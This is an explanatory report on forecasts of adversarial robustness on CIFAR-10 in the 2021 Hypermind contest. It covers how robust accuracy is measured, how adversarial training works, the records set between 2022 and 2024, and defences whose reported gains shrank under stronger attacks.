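# Forecasts of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 Hypermind contest

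## What the 2021 contest asked and how robustness is measured

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid forecasters to predict how accurately the best image classifier would label CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after an attacker had slightly altered each picture. For the first deadline, 30 June 2022, the crowd's point forecast was 70.4%, and the actual accuracy was 66.6%. On the contest's three other machine-learning benchmarks, the first year's progress exceeded the forecast.

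CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each belonging to one of ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Researchers train a classifier on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. Ordinary networks do well on this test. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attack, includes one conventionally trained network for comparison. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, is 94.78%, but its accuracy under attack is 0.0%.

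That collapse comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An attacker who knows the network's internals can calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each colour value of each pixel makes the correct label less likely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and shifting them all a little in the harmful direction can change the network's answer while a person still sees the same frog.

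The changes must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the frog with a truck. RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table uses a perturbation budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value, on its scale of 0 to 255, move by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. If δ is the list of changes, expressed as fractions of that range, the attacker must keep ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, traces this setting to the work on adversarial training described below.

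The budget is a convention that covers only small changes to an image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, takes its thresholds from the literature, where they are set so that the true label should stay the same. It describes resistance to such changes as a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness. In an example from the RobustBench software guide, the conventionally trained network scored 74.4% on test images with heavy simulated fog, while three networks trained to resist attack scored only 22.0% to 38.8%. Such training does help on average across the whole range of simulated blurs, noises and weather.

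### From a definition to a score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the perturbation budget. As a formula:

robust accuracy = (number of test images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255) ÷ (number of test images)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its correct label. The classifier must be right for every change within the budget, so an image counts as an error if even one such change causes a mistake. A robust accuracy of 66.6% means that the model correctly classifies about 6,660 of the 10,000 test images under every attack tried. The other 3,340 include images it mislabels even without an attack. The model that led the leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so it mislabelled 777 unaltered images and another 2,567 under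 attack.

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because it covers the attacks tried rather than every δ. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better attack might have worked. Checking every possible change is infeasible, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Some researchers compute a lower bound by proving that no change within the budget can alter certain labels, but these bounds are often far below the true value unless the training was designed around the proof. RobustBench lists one network trained this way, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

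A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, even in a small example. In the same software guide, Croce and colleagues test a well-known 2019 model on just 50 images, 46 of which it labels correctly. A simple standard attack leaves its accuracy at 58%. A better-tuned attack makes the model mislabel 19 of the 46, which leaves accuracy at 54%, and another attack then adds one more error, for 52%.

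For years this was a serious problem in published research, because the people who invented a defence also chose the attacks used to test it. To address this, the leaderboard adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks with nothing for the user to tune. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two new attacks with two existing ones.

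Both new attacks refine projected gradient descent, or PGD, the most common method. PGD computes how the model's loss (a measure of its error) responds to each colour value, moves every value a step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. The usual version keeps its step size fixed, and a poorly chosen size makes the attack stall. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps and checks progress at set points. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best altered image so far.

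The two new attacks raise different losses. One raises cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When a model is extremely confident, that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any of its decisions, so a model can look more robust than it is. The other attack therefore uses a ratio that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. AutoAttack runs a variant of this attack that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

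Of the two older attacks, FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than the worst change within a given budget. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it is useful against models whose gradients are misleading. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that move the model's scores closer to a misclassification. On the leaderboard, the four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that no earlier attack has broken, and an image counts against the model if any attack succeeds on it.

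Croce and Hein tested the set on 49 models from recent papers, excluding models with random components. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another fell from 31.4% to zero.

Because the test is fixed, people can design defences that defeat these four attacks and no others. To guard against this, RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that use randomness, and models that run an optimisation procedure while classifying, since these features often hinder attacks without adding much real robustness. It also lists each model's AutoAttack score alongside its best known robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has reported. For most models the two are equal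 or nearly so. For the 2021 leader they are 66.58% and 66.56%, a difference of two images.

The gap is occasionally large. A model presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on adversarial examples made on the older model it was built from. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack was run with 30 random starts instead of one. Talluri also cites a later attack that found lower figures than AutoAttack for 16 of 20 defended models, so even the figures in the best known column are better read as upper bounds that may still fall. Even so, *VanillaBench* (2026) describes the leaderboard as still the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

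### Adversarial training and the record up to 2021

Nearly all the progress on this measure has come from one idea, adversarial training: the developers train the model on adversarial examples made afresh during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work built on. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

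minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights held fixed, find the change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights for which even that worst change does little damage. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

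In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, the procedure picks a random starting point within the budget around every image and runs a short PGD attack from there. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a total limit of 8. The procedure then computes the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The next batch gets new adversarial examples, made against the updated weights. This takes a lot of computation because each adjustment of the weights requires seven attack steps first.

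Adversarial training aims to lower the worst-case loss, but each step uses the loss at only one altered image, so it is not obvious that it should work. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth enough and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so Mądry and colleagues tested the method by experiment. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered, which suggested that an attacker relying on gradients would struggle to do much better. The worst-case loss also fell steadily during training.

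Robustness depends a good deal on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained against a one-step attack learned to resist that attack but had no defence against PGD. Robustness also depends on network size, since a boundary that keeps a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. With a network ten times wider than the standard one, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy against their hardest attack. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and later robust models also lost some clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues called their result "still far from satisfactory" but thought that robust networks might be within reach.

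Their model, published at a conference in 2018, scores 44.04% on RobustBench. A 2019 model that trained on additional unlabelled images raised the figure to 59.53%. By October 2020 the best was 65.87%, and in March 2021 a paper on data augmentation (training on modified copies of the images) raised it to 66.56%. The later models were all refinements of the 2017 recipe, with more data, larger networks and better training practices such as stopping early. Gains had already shrunk, from 15 points between the first and second of these models to about six between the second and third, and 0.7 in the last five months.

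The 66.56% model still ranked first when Croce and colleagues revised their paper in October 2021, so it was presumably the record forecasters knew of in August. Compared with that record, 70.4% meant a gain of nearly four points in ten months.

### The contest's rules and interface

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Besides adversarial CIFAR-10, it covered MATH, a set of mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level; and Something Something v2, a test of video recognition. Two more questions were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, split across four deadlines on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The prizes totalled $30,000, and the yearly amount rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025.

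Steinhardt estimated that 60 to 70 people took part and that the average payout was about $80 per benchmark over the four years. If Hypermind divided the 2022 money evenly among the six questions, the prize for the first CIFAR-10 deadline was $500, or about $8 per participant. Steinhardt acknowledged that the payouts may have been too small to make people try hard.

Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters maximise their expected reward by stating what they believe. For a yes-or-no event, the reward could be 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). Someone who believes the chance is 70% then expects a reward of 0.79 if they say 70%, but only 0.70 if they say 100%. The same principle applies to forecasts of a quantity, where the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values.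 A fixed prize pool only approximates this, because each person's winnings also depend on how everyone else scores.

Participants had to submit such a distribution, not just a number, so we can check the crowd's credible intervals (the ranges to which it gave a stated probability, such as 90%) as well as its point forecast. *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021), a note on an earlier AI contest, explains how Hypermind collected and combined the answers. Users set the peak, standard deviation (width) and skew of a curve, and drew another curve for what they thought the crowd would say. The method then gives extra weight to values that prove more popular than people expected, and reports the mean of the resulting distribution as the point forecast. If Hypermind did the same in August 2021, the 70.4% is a mean of this kind, not a simple average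 of sixty-odd guesses.

The interface also capped how wide a curve could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions in 2021, objected strongly to the limits, which varied from question to question and seemed arbitrary to him. He would have made all his forecasts substantially wider if the software had let him. He thought it was a waste to pay for forecasts and then prevent people from showing how much probability they gave to extreme outcomes. Steinhardt later granted that the cap could have made the credible intervals too narrow. The objection applies mostly to those intervals and less to the point forecast, although a forecaster who cannot draw a long tail on one side may shift the whole curve to compensate.

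Lifland's other complaint was about the prizes. Because the pool was zero-sum, anyone who explained their reasoning was helping competitors, and the question pages contained very little discussion. (He posted links to his own reasoning anyway.)

The exact rule for settling the CIFAR-10 question remains unconfirmed, including which of RobustBench's two columns counted. Steinhardt's 66.6% fits a ranking by best known robust accuracy. The choice of column could have mattered, because a ranking by AutoAttack score would have put the answer above the crowd's forecast if the NeurIPS model that scored 71.28% was on the leaderboard by June 2022.

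Lifland predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress, including CIFAR-10. This was the right direction to differ from the crowd on robustness, but the wrong one on MATH and MMLU. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he finished the first year 70th of 146 entrants, about twice the number of entrants Steinhardt gives.

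## The first result, June 2022, and Steinhardt's reading of it

The first deadline passed on 30 June 2022, and Steinhardt compared the results with the forecasts soon afterwards.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Specialised knowledge, through multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
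| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Labelling images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The crowd's error on MATH was about ten times its error on CIFAR-10. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The crowd expected it to rise by 5.8 points in the first year, but it rose by 43.4. The crowd had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. The 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt was told was a coincidence. If it had come out a day later, the outcome would have been very different.

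How surprising a result was depends on how widely the crowd had spread its probability, as well as on the difference in points. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, far into the upper tails. For a well-calibrated forecaster, results should fall outside these intervals on one question in ten. If the four questions were independent, two or more misses would occur about 5% of the time. But they were probably not independent, since a good year for language models would raise both the MATH and MMLU scores.

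Steinhardt described the other two results as somewhat in the tails of the crowd's forecasts, but where the crowd had still put non-negligible probability, so the crowd was only mildly wrong about CIFAR-10. Hypermind's cap on the width of forecasts may also have made some misses look worse than they were. Lifland gave a 40% chance that a looser cap would have brought the MMLU result inside his own 90% interval, and thought it might have done the same for the crowd's. He doubted that it would have done so for his MATH forecast.

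### A record that did not move

The record seems not to have improved in the contest's first year. The 66.6% result matches the 66.56% model from March 2021, five months before the contest opened. A copy of the RobustBench software guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues shows the ranking from around the deadline, with the March 2021 model still first. Its latest news item is from May 2022, and the newest paper it lists is from March 2022. The guide covers only downloadable models, but in the April 2026 version of the full RobustBench leaderboard, every model with a higher best known robust accuracy is dated 2023 or later.

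The crowd's forecast of 70.4% was reasonable given the trend. The record had risen by seven points in the 15 months up to March 2021, and another 15 months at that pace would have brought it to 73.6% by the deadline. The slower pace of the five months before March 2021 would have brought it to 68.6%.

Scores also improved among models trained without extra images from outside CIFAR-10, which the record model had used. The best of these models scored 64.58% in March 2021. A model in a NeurIPS 2021 paper reached 66.10% after training on 100 million synthetic images, which was 46 test images short of the overall record. Forecasters were asked only about the best overall score, so this gain of 1.5 points did not count.

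### How 71.28% became 64.20%

The NeurIPS 2021 model that did much better under AutoAttack than under a later attack could have reversed the result. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a network layer that is meant to damp small disturbances. The earlier part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, z(0). The new layer lets those numbers change for a fixed time T according to a differential equation:

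dz/dt = f(z)

The last layer then computes the class from z(T). At an equilibrium, a point where f(z) = 0, z stays constant. The equilibrium is stable, meaning that nearby points drift back towards it, if all eigenvalues of the matrix of f's partial derivatives there have negative real parts. An attacker's alteration shifts z(0). If the shift is small and z(0) lies near a stable equilibrium, the shift should fade by time T.

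Calculating eigenvalues throughout training would be slow, so Kang and colleagues used a simpler condition that guarantees the same property. Each diagonal entry of the matrix must be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Training penalises departures from this condition. The last layer has fixed weights that keep the classes as far apart as possible, to keep their stable regions separate.

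In the paper, the new layer raised the AutoAttack score of an existing adversarially trained model from 53.69% to 57.76%. Adding the layer to the record model of March 2021 produced a score of 71.28%, 0.9 points above the crowd's forecast.

The improvement disappeared under a better attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found a flaw in how Kang and colleagues had tested the smaller model. Besides attacking the full model directly, Kang and colleagues had generated adversarial examples against the underlying model and tested them on the full one, a sensible check because the new layer might hide the gradients that a direct attack needs. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model it is attacking. The underlying model was already robust, so most of the supposed adversarial examples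 were unaltered images.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead ran their improved version of PGD on every image and kept the altered image that raised the loss most, whether or not it fooled the underlying model. On 1,000 test images, this attack cut the smaller model's robust accuracy to 52.2%, below the 53.9% that the underlying model achieved without the new layer. The larger model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 65.02%. Counting an image as an error if either this attack or AutoAttack succeeded lowered that figure to 64.20%, about 2.4 points below the record model's accuracy without the new layer.

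Kang and colleagues had noticed a warning sign in one of their own CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a larger perturbation budget. A direct PGD attack left accuracy at 55.59%, but examples made on an ordinary network cut it to 34%. A direct attack should normally do more damage than examples made on another network. They suggested hidden gradients as a possible reason, though the direct attack was stronger in another experiment.

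Croce, Gowal and colleagues published their paper in February 2022, four months before the deadline, and the copy of the software guide already lists the model at 64.20%, so that was the model's current figure at the deadline. Anyone who used the leaderboard's best known figures in June 2022 would have got 66.56%. With the AutoAttack score of 71.28%, all four benchmarks would have beaten their forecasts, and Steinhardt would have had no contrast to explain.

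Other published claims were further off. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested nine recent defences that adapt to each image as they classify it, and found that all nine papers had overstated robustness. One defence, presented at the 2022 AAAI conference, had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, almost nine points above the crowd's forecast. It adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in its original label. This almost never changes the label, so it adds no real robustness, but it disrupts attacks that rely on the confidence scores. An attack that uses only the final label left accuracy at 66.6%, with or without the defence. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

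Robustness on CIFAR-10 is harder to forecast than performance on MATH because other researchers try to lower each new robustness score, while a new MATH score stands unless someone finds a mistake in it. Forecasters had to predict both how well the best defence would do and how much of its reported gain later attacks would remove.

### Are capabilities outrunning safety?

Steinhardt concluded that progress on capabilities had been significantly faster than forecasters expected, and progress on robustness somewhat slower. He called the second finding "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that safety properties were improving slowly while capabilities improved quickly. He hoped more work on AI safety would help safety keep pace with capabilities. Scott Alexander shared the result in a list of links on Astral Codex Ten. The passage appears in an index of the blog under *Jacob Steinhardt*,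 including the line "While forecasters underpredicted progress on capabilities, they overpredicted progress on robustness."

Steinhardt also thought that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd. In 2021 he had been surprised that the crowd expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed his own expectations were already more aggressive than the typical researcher's. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond existing models. He admitted that he had no preregistered forecasts from researchers to prove this. His evidence is all about capabilities, so it doesn't show whether researchers, like the crowd, would have been too optimistic about robustness.

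He then considered whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job. Besides the small prizes and the limits of the interface, he wondered whether people used to geopolitical questions had the right skills. (His count of participants is probably per benchmark, which would explain why Hypermind ranked about twice as many people overall.)

To answer these doubts, Steinhardt pointed to a separate forecast he had commissioned from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, for about $2,500. He paid its members a high hourly rate, and they used software that let them draw any distribution they liked. They forecast the best MATH score for 2026, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution. Steinhardt added that the Hypermind crowd had done better than he had, so it did not lack any obvious expertise.

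This is a good defence of the claim that progress on MATH was surprising, but it doesn't help much with CIFAR-10, for which Steinhardt cited no second group of forecasters. He later became less confident in the Hypermind crowd, writing that its members "seemed not super good at AI questions" or had not tried hard enough. He noted, however, that the stronger, AI-focused forecasters he had consulted were also surprised by the pace of progress. If the crowd was weak, the shortfall on robustness may mean only that its forecast was too high. Lifland, at least, had expected slower progress on that question.

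The age of the benchmarks may also explain much of the contrast. MATH and MMLU were new, and researchers had tried few methods on them. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, responded to Steinhardt's results by recalling LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland later wrote that his mistakes included neglecting such cases and underestimating how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Researchers had been working on adversarial CIFAR-10 since at least 2017, however, and had probably already found the easy improvements. The video benchmark is a closer comparison, since it also tests vision, and the crowd's forecast for it was only 2.3 points too low.

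The slow progress matters even though the benchmark is old. The record model still failed on a third of the test images, so there was plenty of room to improve. Lack of attention doesn't explain the slow progress either, since Croce and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness in their software guide. The problem is precisely defined and easy to score, and that it remains unsolved after so much work gives some reason to expect that vaguer safety problems will be hard too.

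It is much less clear that resistance to slight changes in colour values can stand for safety in general. The software guide gives security as one reason such robustness is still worth studying, but also lists transfer learning, interpretability and the training of image generators. Progress on this measure could stall while other safety research moved ahead, or the reverse. The result is decent evidence that one well-studied robustness problem was proving hard to solve, but weak evidence about safety research as a whole.

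Other forecasters soon used the result in arguments about AI risk. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts estimated catastrophic risks in a tournament. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarised their reasoning in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* One argument for expecting advanced AI to have harmful goals was that safety was not progressing as fast as AI development. A footnote supporting this argument quotes one team, which called the Hypermind result "an isolated, but illustrative, data point" and described CIFAR-10 as only "somewhat related to AI safety".

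On the other side, forecasters in the tournament argued that AI safety was a growing field and that AI systems might help with it. Hadshar and the institute don't report how much the Hypermind result changed anyone's estimate. In a later online discussion, someone asked for the evidence behind a remark about forecasts of safety progress. Another commenter traced the remark through that footnote to Steinhardt's review and found no other predictions.

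## The robustness record at the later deadlines, 2023 to 2026

In his second review, in 2023, Steinhardt scored only MATH and MMLU, which he considered the most notable of the four benchmarks. Neither he nor Hypermind appears to have published a result for the CIFAR-10 question after 2022. The later figures here are therefore reconstructed from RobustBench and the dates of the papers behind its entries.

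The record of 66.56% stood for almost two years, until Wang, Pang and colleagues reported 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, posted in February 2023. This was the first result above 70.4%, the crowd's forecast for June 2022. It came seven months after that deadline and exceeded the forecast by 29 test images. Peng, Xu and colleagues reached 71.07% in *Robust Principles*, posted in August 2023, too late for the June 2023 deadline. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% with their best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, posted in April 2024.

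| Deadline | Best known robust accuracy | Source of the model | Gain in points since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 66.56% | March 2021 paper on data augmentation | |
| 30 June 2023 | 70.69% | Wang and colleagues | 4.13 |
| 30 June 2024 | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 3.02 |
| 30 June 2025 | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 0 |

The 2024 figure is the least certain. On 9 June 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) still gave 71.07% as the highest score on the leaderboard. If the question counted only listed models, and RobustBench did not add the new model in the next three weeks, the answer was 71.07%.

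The 73.71% model still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. *VanillaBench*, which appeared in July 2026, catalogued the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models and listed none published after 2024. This might mean that nobody has beaten the record, or that researchers have stopped submitting models.

Steinhardt published the crowd's CIFAR-10 forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 only as a chart without numbers, so their errors can't be calculated. Hypermind also took new forecasts during the contest (it accepted forecasts for the 2023 language results until August 2022), so the original curves may not show the crowd's final forecasts.

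### More and better training images

Adversarial training needs a lot of data. With only 50,000 images, a network eventually memorises them and the altered versions used in training. Its robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and stopping training early limits it.

Wang and colleagues supplemented CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the method used no outside photographs. In the record run, real images made up a fifth of each training batch and synthetic ones the rest. Training ran for 2,000 passes of 50,000 images each. Each real image appeared about 400 times but the average synthetic image fewer than twice, so memorising synthetic images was of little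 use. Wang and colleagues found that the synthetic images eliminated robust overfitting and narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

The quality of the synthetic images mattered as well as their number. The NeurIPS 2021 model that reached 66.10% had trained on twice as many synthetic images as Wang and colleagues used, but from an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues changed little else in the established training procedure. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images, where lower is better. The new generator scored 1.97 and the old one 3.17, although people can't see the difference. With a smaller network, one million of the new images gave a robust accuracy of 63.35%, almost exactly the same as 100 million of the old ones. Some of this improvement may come from better labels, since the new generator produced images of a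 requested class, while the earlier work had to label its images afterwards.

The large network scored 65.54% with one million synthetic images, 67.92% with five million and 70.69% with 50 million. These runs also differed in training length, so the extra images do not account for the whole rise. In the smaller network, 20 million images with longer training gave a slightly higher score than 50 million with shorter training.

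Peng and colleagues worked on the network's design instead. Most robust models used the WideResNet, a design from 2016, and earlier papers disagreed about which changes to it helped. Peng and colleagues tested components on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, then applied their conclusions to CIFAR-10. They found that deep, narrow networks did better than shallow, wide ones. To compare shapes, they divided each stage's width (its number of channels) by its depth (its number of blocks) and averaged this ratio over all stages but the last. The best range for the average was 7.5 to 13.5, compared with 32 for the common ResNet-50.

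They also favoured overlapping filters at the input, smooth activation functions, and small added blocks that learn how much weight to give each channel. These changes improved robustness much less than better data did. In one CIFAR-10 comparison they raised robust accuracy from 65.02% to 66.33%. With 50 million synthetic images, they produced the 71.07% model, which beat the previous record by only 0.38 points.

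### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. By varying the generator and its number of steps, they produced images of seven quality levels. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. One of them has this form:

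L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. In the full version, B and E also depend on image quality, and poor images raise E. A, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs.

The fitted laws implied that network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters, less than a third the size of the earlier one, with the same amount of computation. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network.

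The 73.71% record took more computation. Its model was trained on 500 million image samples, drawn mostly from 300 million distinct synthetic images, and training required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each update used ten attack steps per image, so it took as much computation as running the network forwards 27 times, compared with about three for normal training.

The same laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. The team also put human performance at about 90%. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, around a billion times the computation used for the record. On 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, that would take about 3,000 years.

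A forecast so far beyond the data is rough, because a small error in a fitted exponent could change the answer by orders of magnitude. It also assumes the same kind of network and training, but Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would need better algorithms and architectures. The successful test with the smaller network makes the nearer part of the curve more credible, and even there each further point takes a great deal of computation. That requirement is probably the best available explanation for the slow progress.

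### Attacks that change the picture

A perfect score may be impossible because some attacks change what a person sees. AutoAttack fooled the record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of Bartoldson's team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images, and the people marked each of their answers as high or low confidence. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid.

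Some of the invalid images had become too unclear to identify. In the other 39%, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct, so a model that classifies these images the way people do is marked wrong.

The three people's average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be an estimated 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly. This is close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. Removing the invalid images raises the estimate to 96.46% and raises the record model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

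Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network, not them. The match between the two estimates of 90% could be partly luck. Even taken at face value, the invalid images account for only about seven of the 26 points the record model lost. They are a reason to doubt that 100% is the right target, but they don't explain why the record stopped near 74%.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the rest. For each class they considered all the images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident enough, then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in:

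d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance in one direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, d is 1, and if it is equal in all 3,072 directions, d is 3,072. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of a class, d was about 10. For the ordinary network on RobustBench, which has a robust accuracy of zero, it was about 3,060. If the network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog lies close to it, and a slight change is enough to move the picture into it.

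Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, but even in the most robust networks the dimension was far above the figures for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues infer that robustness will require much lower-dimensional regions. The correlation supports this inference, but their samples began as noise, which already varies in every direction. A high dimension may therefore mainly show that small changes to noise can make a network confident, which is close to what they set out to explain.

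### Gains that shrank under stronger attacks

Two defences from 2024 appeared to beat these records, but stronger attacks removed much or all of the improvement. The first, MeanSparse, modifies a network after adversarial training. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around a feature's average carry little information about the image but give an attacker room to work. For each channel they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, then inserted this rule before each activation function:

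output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Here a is the incoming value and α sets how much variation the rule removes. Applying the rule to Peng and colleagues' model raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A later version, built on the 73.71% model, scored 75.28%.

Within the flattened range the output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Because this would interfere with training, Amini and colleagues added the rule afterwards. Zero gradients also interfere with attacks, so a stronger attack used a smooth approximation of the rule to calculate gradients. According to RobustBench, this reduced the two scores to 68.94% and 73.10%. Both are lower than the scores of the original models without MeanSparse.

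*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) claimed much higher robust accuracy for the second defence, about 72% under AutoAttack without any adversarial training and about 78% with a little. The network receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise and shifts, and makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. A procedure called CrossMax combines the predictions, first rescaling the scores so that no layer or class can dominate. It then takes a middling score for each class, such as the median or the third highest, so an attacker has to fool several layers at once.

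In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with the defense's released code. Its accuracy on 100 test images was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a plain PGD attack with 500 steps. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they made the adversarial examples on a copy that averaged the layers' predictions and tested them on the real model. Averaging the gradient over many random versions of each image reduced it to 27.5%, and further tuning reduced it to 11.3%. CrossMax and the defense's randomness had mostly hidden the gradients from AutoAttack.

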